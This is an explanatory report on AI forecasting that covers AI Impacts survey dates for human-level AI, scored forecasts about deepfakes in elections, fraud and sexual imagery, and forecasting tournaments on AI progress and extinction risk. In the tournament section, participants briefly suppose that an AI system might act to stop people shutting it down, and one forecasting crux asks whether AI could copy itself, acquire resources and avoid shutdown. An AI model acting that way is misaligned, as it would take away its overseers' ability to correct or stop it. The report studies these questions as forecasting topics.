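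In December 2024 the two dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. The gap was about 76 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected people to build AI that does everything better than they do "and then effectively sit on that for several generations". By the survey's dates, machines would also be better and cheaper than people at AI research for part of that time.

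Few respondents, if any, contradicted themselves in this way. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents randomly receive one of the possible questions at each stage of the survey. In 2023, the 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and the 774 on full automation add up to fewer than the 2,778 people who took part. The gap therefore seems to be between two random groups from the same population, which is still puzzling because random groups of this size should have nearly the same beliefs.

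The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation also appears in respondents' raw answers, before any curve fitting, so averaging alone doesn't explain it. In 2023, when respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. The median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

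Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason, but they list several candidates.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific work continues without major disruption. People who expect a war or some other catastrophe might therefore give later dates for full automation, which could explain part of the gap between the two forecasts. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years, and full automation an average chance of 25% within 50 years. If disruption were the only cause of the gap, they would have to think it more likely than not that something will derail AI research in the next half century. The survey had no question about this.

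**Physical work.** When AI Impacts tested the questions in interviews, it seemed possible that people pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Other survey answers are evidence against this. AI Impacts asked the full-automation group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for healthcare. Respondents also expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house within 17.

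Respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and thought about adoption instead, imagining a world in which machines had actually taken over every job. This possibility also came up in the interviews. The mistake would be easy to make, since an occupation involves employers, licences and customers, and "every job automated" sounds like a description of society. But the survey did not directly test how respondents read the question.

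Respondents who were asked about full automation first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they had named as one of the last. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines might not master for a century is likely to give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group did not do this exercise.

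The dates for single occupations are the most useful evidence on these explanations. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons later than the other group expected machines to do every task, and AI researchers later still. The gap therefore appears even for a single occupation, including AI research, which involves little physical work, so it does not come only from the difficulty of imagining the last job. The other group's estimate for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years longer than its estimate for every task, although that question did not mention jobs. People seem to give earlier dates for an abstract, all-inclusive milestone than for a specific piece of difficult work that it includes. Three years is small beside the 69-year gap, though, so thinking about occupations probably has some further effect.

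AI Impacts also estimated the date in a third way, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their own area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, then at the same speed the rest will take *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* years. For example, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need 20 more. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. Most respondents also thought that progress in their area had sped up during their careers, which the calculation ignores. These answers give some support to the earlier date, but each researcher judged only one area, and machines won't be able to do everything until the last areas reach human level.

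The 2023 survey produced an earlier date for HLMI and a later one for full automation, but readers mostly hear about the earlier one. Of the first 20 articles Adamczewski found citing the survey, seven gave at least one of these dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Songs, software and bestselling fiction

The survey also asks about narrower milestones, 39 of them in 2023. A milestone is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

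The group expected 33 of the 39 tasks to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks with at least an even chance by 2028 included:

- producing a new song that listeners could not distinguish from the work of a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift;
- building a website that handles payments, from scratch and without human help beyond a specification;
- downloading an open-source language model and fine-tuning it (training it further to improve its score on some test) from a one-sentence instruction.

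The last two were new in 2023, so they have no earlier date to compare with. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for AI to write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, which put the expected date around 2030. The expected date for the full automation of AI researchers moved 25 years earlier.

These were among the larger changes. On average, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both years moved one year earlier; 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period. The task dates may have moved less partly because many were already only a few years away, so they could not have moved 13 years earlier.

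Grace and colleagues found, however, that the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had moved later since 2016, and only three had moved earlier. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. Some of this shift may come from the survey's design. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI could already do them, and people answer in years from the day of the survey. If respondents in 2016 and in 2023 both say "about five years", the calendar date moves seven years later even though nobody has become more pessimistic.

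The six tasks with forecast waits of more than ten years were replicating a published machine-learning study (12 years), working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12), wiring a house (17), carrying out a machine-learning study good enough for a leading conference (19) and two kinds of original mathematics.

### Low response, self-selection and incoherence

More than four in five of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 and 2023 did not take part, and in 2024 nine in ten did not. AI Impacts says this is normal. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, of similar size, had a response rate of 4%. To raise its response rate, AI Impacts sent several reminders and offered $50 for a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes. It had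 first tested the invitation with and without payment on two small groups, and many more people replied when offered payment.

A survey with a normal response rate can still have an unrepresentative sample, so comparing respondents with non-respondents is more informative. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

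Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with views on HLMI. The clearest exception was region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The comparison can't detect differences in opinion between people with the same employer, region and citation count. It also predates the 2024 round, when the concern about missing company staff became more serious.

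The second criticism is that people with strong views about AI may have been keener to answer. This matters most for the answers on human extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised, but people who worry about powerful AI might also expect it sooner. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have learned more. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

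There is less evidence about people who did not respond because they disliked the project. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision. Twelve of the many thousands did so, and two of them objected to the consequences of this kind of research. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

Many questions have far fewer answers than the survey had participants, mainly because AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random fraction of people to keep the survey short. Some critics also took the gap as a sign that respondents had skipped questions or given up partway. In 2023, however, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, on average, and 95% of participants finished the survey. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. Dropping out is a more reasonable worry for 2022, when only 536 of 738 participants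 (73%) finished.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the forecasts are incoherent, and AI Impacts largely concedes it. Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious weaknesses. Respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. She argues that asking questions in several ways reveals inconsistency that a single version of each would hide, and that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about AI anyway. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

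Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when the errors are independent and cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove an error that a question's wording causes in most respondents. In 2023, each version of the HLMI question received more than 800 usable answers, and the forecasts from the two versions were still 17 years apart. Comparisons between rounds are safer than any single date because the wording has stayed almost the same since 2016, so any bias it introduces should be similar each time.

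## Forecasts about deepfakes, 2018 to 2026

Forecasts about deepfakes are easier to check than those in the AI Impacts surveys, because many of them named an election or a year that has now passed, while most of the survey dates are still in the future. Deepfakes are synthetic video, audio or images that pass as real. The word comes from the pseudonym of someone who, in December 2017, used AI to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. Researchers soon worried that politicians' faces would be used too.

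### The first warnings and a wager

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deep Fakes*, made the most detailed early case for concern. They expected the ability to make deepfakes to spread quickly because it requires knowledge and software rather than scarce materials such as enriched uranium. Social media would carry the fakes to large audiences, since people readily share new and negative information. Elections were especially exposed because voters make an irreversible decision on a fixed day, so an attacker could release a fake early enough for it to circulate but too late for the victim to disprove it. They thought such attacks were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

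*Deep Fakes* also predicts that once people know recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a fake. Chesney and Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" and pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Warning people about deepfakes therefore helps liars, even if no deepfake ever fools anyone.

"Sooner or later" sets no deadline, so events cannot prove that forecast wrong. In June 2018, by contrast, researchers bet on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the stakes as Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" camp and tropical tiki drinks for the "no" camp. The bet covered campaigns anywhere in the world, according to a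 *Wired* report quoted in Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018), although the IEEE Spectrum headline mentions the American midterms that November. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet on yes.

Those who bet "no" seem to have won. In Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes*, published in mid-December 2018, Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, wrote that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. The following year, someone distorted ordinary footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her speech sound slurred. The video passed three million views, more than the bet required, but it was not a deepfake. Valley News reported that no AI-made video had yet caused a political scandal in the United States.

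Hwang had predicted this kind of thing. He argued that propagandists want to spread as much disinformation as they can for as little money as possible, and that a Photoshop job or a false caption cost far less than a deepfake. He also bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections.

Others expected worse. In August 2019, experts quoted in GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* thought deepfakes would probably be a grave threat to the 2020 election unless news organisations adopted strict policies. A computer scientist cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Surviving the first ‘deepfake’ election* said the videos could become undetectable by the end of the campaign. Opinion had shifted before the vote, and the experts in CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* doubted that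 a fake of a candidate would disrupt the election. They worried more that people would distrust real footage.

Hwang's forecast was right again in the 2020 election. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, concluded that synthetic media had very little impact on it. Perhaps the only notable incident was a disinformation campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter, which used an invented person with an AI-generated profile picture.

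### Ninety percent of online content

The best-known forecast in this debate is that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. It spread from one sentence in *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes and crime by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol wrote that experts estimated that "as much as" 90% "may" be synthetically generated by then. Its only source for the figure is a 2020 book by the commentator Nina Schick, cited without a page number. Europol consulted more than 80 law enforcement experts in workshops for the report but did not attribute the figure to them. As far as the reference shows, the "experts" were one author, and Europol gave no survey, measurement or calculation to support the figure.

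The headline of Harrison's *Experts*, a news article about the report, soon dropped the qualifications and stated that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated by 2026, though the article quoted Europol's sentence accurately. Schick herself was not especially alarmist. In 80,000 Hours' *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, she blamed hysterical reporting for the fear that a fake video might start a nuclear war, and thought that sophisticated deepfakes were harder to make than people believed. But she expected YouTubers to match the output of Hollywood studios by 2030.

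People who sold the technology made similar forecasts. Riparbelli (2025), who runs the AI video company Synthesia, recalled in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that five years earlier he had predicted 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He admitted that the share was hard to measure, but still expected it to get close to 95% in the coming years.

Neither forecast specified what to count. The shares of web pages, uploaded videos and what people watch could be very different. Europol's definition of synthetic media also includes anything "manipulated" using AI, which might cover any photograph that a phone has automatically sharpened.

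The closest thing to a test of the 90% forecast is a study of written articles by the marketing firm Graphite. According to the claim-checking site Lenz, Graphite analysed more than 65,000 randomly chosen web articles of at least 100 words. UTS (2026), which also cites the Europol report, gives Graphite's conclusion that AI now writes about as many online articles as people do. That is well short of 90%, even though text is probably the easiest kind of content to automate.

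### The elections of 2024

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, before the elections of 2024, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI making it easy to spread false information, with deepfakes as the example, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", the highest figure for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79%. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might have chosen "extreme" because the scenario seemed likely, disastrous, or both, so these answers aren't probabilities.

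The forecasts for 2024 resembled Chesney and Citron's. In August, McKenzie (2023) reported in *Is That Real?* that political experts at the University of Virginia had warned that campaigns could turn an election by releasing deepfake advertisements at the last minute. Something similar happened in Slovakia a few weeks later, when a recording, apparently made with AI, emerged in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. It came out two days before the vote, during a legal pause in campaigning, as Morgan Meaker described in *Wired*. Šimečka's party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

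Cloned voices also turned up in campaigns in India, Britain, Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Counts from 2024 nevertheless suggest that deepfakes were a small part of election misinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a *Wired* database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. They judged that the deceptive ones could have been imitated cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both counts leave out fakes that nobody reported, including those sent in private messages.

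### Fraud and sexual imagery

Sexual deepfakes were already doing serious harm while most forecasters were still waiting for a harmful political deepfake. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* cites a count of about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them sexual. Nearly all of the sexual videos put women's faces into pornography without the women's consent. In April 2018, two months before the cocktail wager, a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub reached more than half of the country's mobile phones within 48 hours. Strangers published her address and threatened to rape and kill her, and she stopped writing for months.

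By December 2020 Sensity, an Amsterdam company that tracks deepfakes, had found 85,047 deepfake videos on popular streaming sites and estimated that the total was doubling every six months.

In 2022, Europol described a fraud in which criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to transfer $35 million. Other schemes aim at large audiences. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes a YouTube stream that took more than $50,000 in two hours, in which a synthetic Musk promised to double viewers' cryptocurrency. A similar stream, featuring a fake of the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive, peaked at 100,000 live views while the company's real event had about 20,000, according to Engadget's *More people watched a fake NVIDIA livestream than the real thing*.

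Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate imagery were well documented, but that there was limited systematic data on how common or severe they were.

The closest thing to a regular measure is the FBI's annual figure for reported losses from cybercrime. It rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert panel, asked for forecasts of this figure between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts, conditional on slow or rapid AI progress by 2030:

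| Losses reported to the FBI in | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts also saw a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in 2031. Many of them expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud.

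Even under rapid progress, the experts' median forecast implies that losses will grow more slowly than they did recently. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, while the 2031 medians imply growth of about 14% a year under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress. If the earlier rate continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as better defences at banks.

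The FBI figure is also a loose measure of harm from deepfakes. It includes many crimes that involve no synthetic media, depends on victims reporting crimes, and leaves out most of the harm from sexual imagery because that harm isn't financial. The first forecast can be scored once the FBI publishes its total for 2026.

### Why forecasters concentrated on elections

The forecasts for the 2018 and 2020 American elections overestimated the effect of deepfakes. The broader claim that a deepfake would eventually decide an election is harder to judge, because nobody can rerun a close vote without the fake.

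They overshot partly because realism matters less in politics than forecasters assumed. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them on Americans in autumn 2020. In one of two experiments, the 5,724 respondents saw an imitation Facebook feed of real news, which in some versions included an invented scandal presented as video, audio, text or a comic sketch (WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). The deepfake videos were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. In a second task, people often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. This gives some support to the liar's dividend, although the experiment measured viewers' doubts rather than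 whether politicians escaped blame.

A deepfake also has to do much less to succeed in fraud or abuse than in politics. A political deepfake has to change many people's minds about someone they already know, while journalists and the victim's campaign try to disprove it. A scammer needs only one employee to trust a voice for the length of a phone call. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake.

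Hwang was right about elections but misjudged which tools would matter. In *Deepfakes*, written for a NATO research centre, Hwang (2020) predicted that fakes from popular apps would become less of a threat over time, because detection software learns from examples and a popular app supplies plenty of them. He therefore thought the greater danger was a small number of sophisticated fakes, which a well-organised disinformation campaign could make with its own model and hold back until a critical moment. He was writing about disinformation, where platforms can scan what people post, but detection software on a social network doesn't protect someone who receives a phone call that uses a cloned voice.

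The warnings may have prevented some of the harm they predicted. By early 2020, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit had introduced rules against deceptive deepfakes, and Texas and California had passed laws against political deepfakes released before elections. The number of fakes these measures stopped is unknown. Hwang's simpler explanation, that cruder methods were cheaper, accounts for much of the early absence of harmful deepfakes.

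Some forecasters did consider crime. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) described ten ways to use deepfakes for financial crime, and a University College London study the same year ranked deepfakes as the most serious AI crime threat. But elections have a set date and a national audience, which makes them convenient subjects for bets and news stories. The victims of sexual deepfakes were mostly women, and their cases got less attention. Even in 2023, none of the eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts question was specifically about fraud or sexual abuse.

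Some of the election forecasts may also have been early rather than wrong. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026) reports that synthetic faces, voices and bodies improved far beyond what many experts had expected a few years earlier. The fakes in the 2020 experiments were much cruder than today's, and Hwang's cost argument is weaker now that AI video is cheap to make.

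## Forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022, and their results

Most people who made forecasts about deepfakes had nothing to gain from being right, but in 2021 and 2022 two research teams paid forecasters for accuracy and asked for probabilities that anyone could later check. AI experts and practised forecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress. The two groups also disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and months of paid debate hardly changed their minds.

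### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both their confidence and their accuracy. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $80 per person per test, or $20 per forecast.

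The most surprising results were on MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group helped create. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was remarkably high.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
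| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside forecasters' 90% prediction intervals. AI did worse than expected only on a test of robustness, which matters for safety.

The MATH score came from Minerva, a language model whose results appeared on 30 June itself. If they had appeared a day later, the best score on 30 June would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The 2021 forecast for June 2023 was also too low, at 21% against a best score of 69.6%, so the timing of Minerva's results does not explain the error.

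Low pay might explain it, and so might Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used different software and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

Steinhardt concluded in 2022 that the forecasters had done badly but that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse. He had himself expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and someone had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He had no recorded predictions from other researchers to check his claim about them.

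A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) changed his mind about the experts. He reported that his own forecasts, registered in July 2022, had held up well, with both results near the middle of his ranges, and that AI experts in a larger 2022 tournament had looked better than the superforecasters there. He thought that experts who register forecasts may be better informed than those who don't, and probably try harder. The expert opinions he had criticised earlier were hallway remarks, while the newer ones were formal probabilities with a little money at stake. His comparison covered only two tests, and he had to judge the tournament's forecasts for 2024 against Metaculus's latest prediction because there were no results yet.

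### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts mostly worked at universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and specialised in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. About 30 of the experts answered the AI questions as specialists.

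Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results, the organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

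The organisers offered prizes for good written explanations as well as for accuracy. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction", meaning towards better forecasts. But for questions about 2050 or 2100, nobody would know the right direction for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had identified this slow feedback as a reason why ordinary tournaments are badly suited to threats to human survival.

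### Reciprocal scoring

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if you expect the other forecasters to be skilled and to work hard, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the truth yourself, because they will be trying to do the same.

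Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can go wrong if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all build careful models and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero, and then none would gain by changing their answer alone. The lazy outcome becomes unstable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work. Organisers therefore need forecasters with good records and a reputation to protect.

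Expecting the others to be biased is also a problem. In a simple version of the paper's model, a forecaster cares about being right with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*. The best answer is then

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

If she expects the others to be unbiased, her own estimate is also her best guess of their average, so she reports it honestly. But if she believes a risk is 2%, expects the others to say 6%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4, or 5%. The 2022 tournament avoided this by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only the predictions counted towards the reciprocal score, so participants had no reason to distort their own forecasts, but they also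 had no direct reward for getting them right.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win it only by lottery. The first two groups' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the third. When forecasting the full range of possible values, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

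This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that the method works for forecasts about 2100. The superforecasters on the 2021 panel were themselves competing for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, and they had a record on such questions, while no panel has a comparable record for 2100.

### The chances of catastrophe and extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

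| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

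Participants who expected low risk argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. More worried participants replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once, that it might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, and that companies would hand over control of important systems because it would be efficient.

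The two groups had similar priorities, although their probabilities differed. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

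Several participants blamed the format in their comments on that announcement. One described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and said replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that written threads suited such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to argue with.

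About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. The experts' 3% forecast is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

The format in which people express very small probabilities also affects their estimates. In a related survey of the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could matter for figures such as 0.0001%.

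Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of experts by reciprocal score, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, and among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 0.088%. This is only weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because that top fifth of experts was just five people, and superforecasters had higher scores than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, not at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, which could explain why they predicted one another better.

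### The search for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, and the study's funder and other effective altruists had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

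Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence had causes other than the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

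Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of their examples is a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's forecast will fall to 6.2%; if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original figure, as they should:

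(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25%

The event would change this person's mind considerably, but they think it is unlikely, so they would usually expect to learn little from it.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would worry them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if there were no such finding by 2030. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the two groups by only about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes.

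The two groups agreed more than expected about the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, and the worried group saw 40%. They differed mostly about timing. The worried group's median forecast for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

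Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Both experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score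 would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
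| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters struggled partly because they had not been following the field. Steinhardt found that in the first round they had given only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts. Secrecy was also an obstacle. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's article had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

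Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

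Individual forecasters did no better than two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these methods do well on such questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat extending the trend.

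### Near-term accuracy and forecasts for 2100

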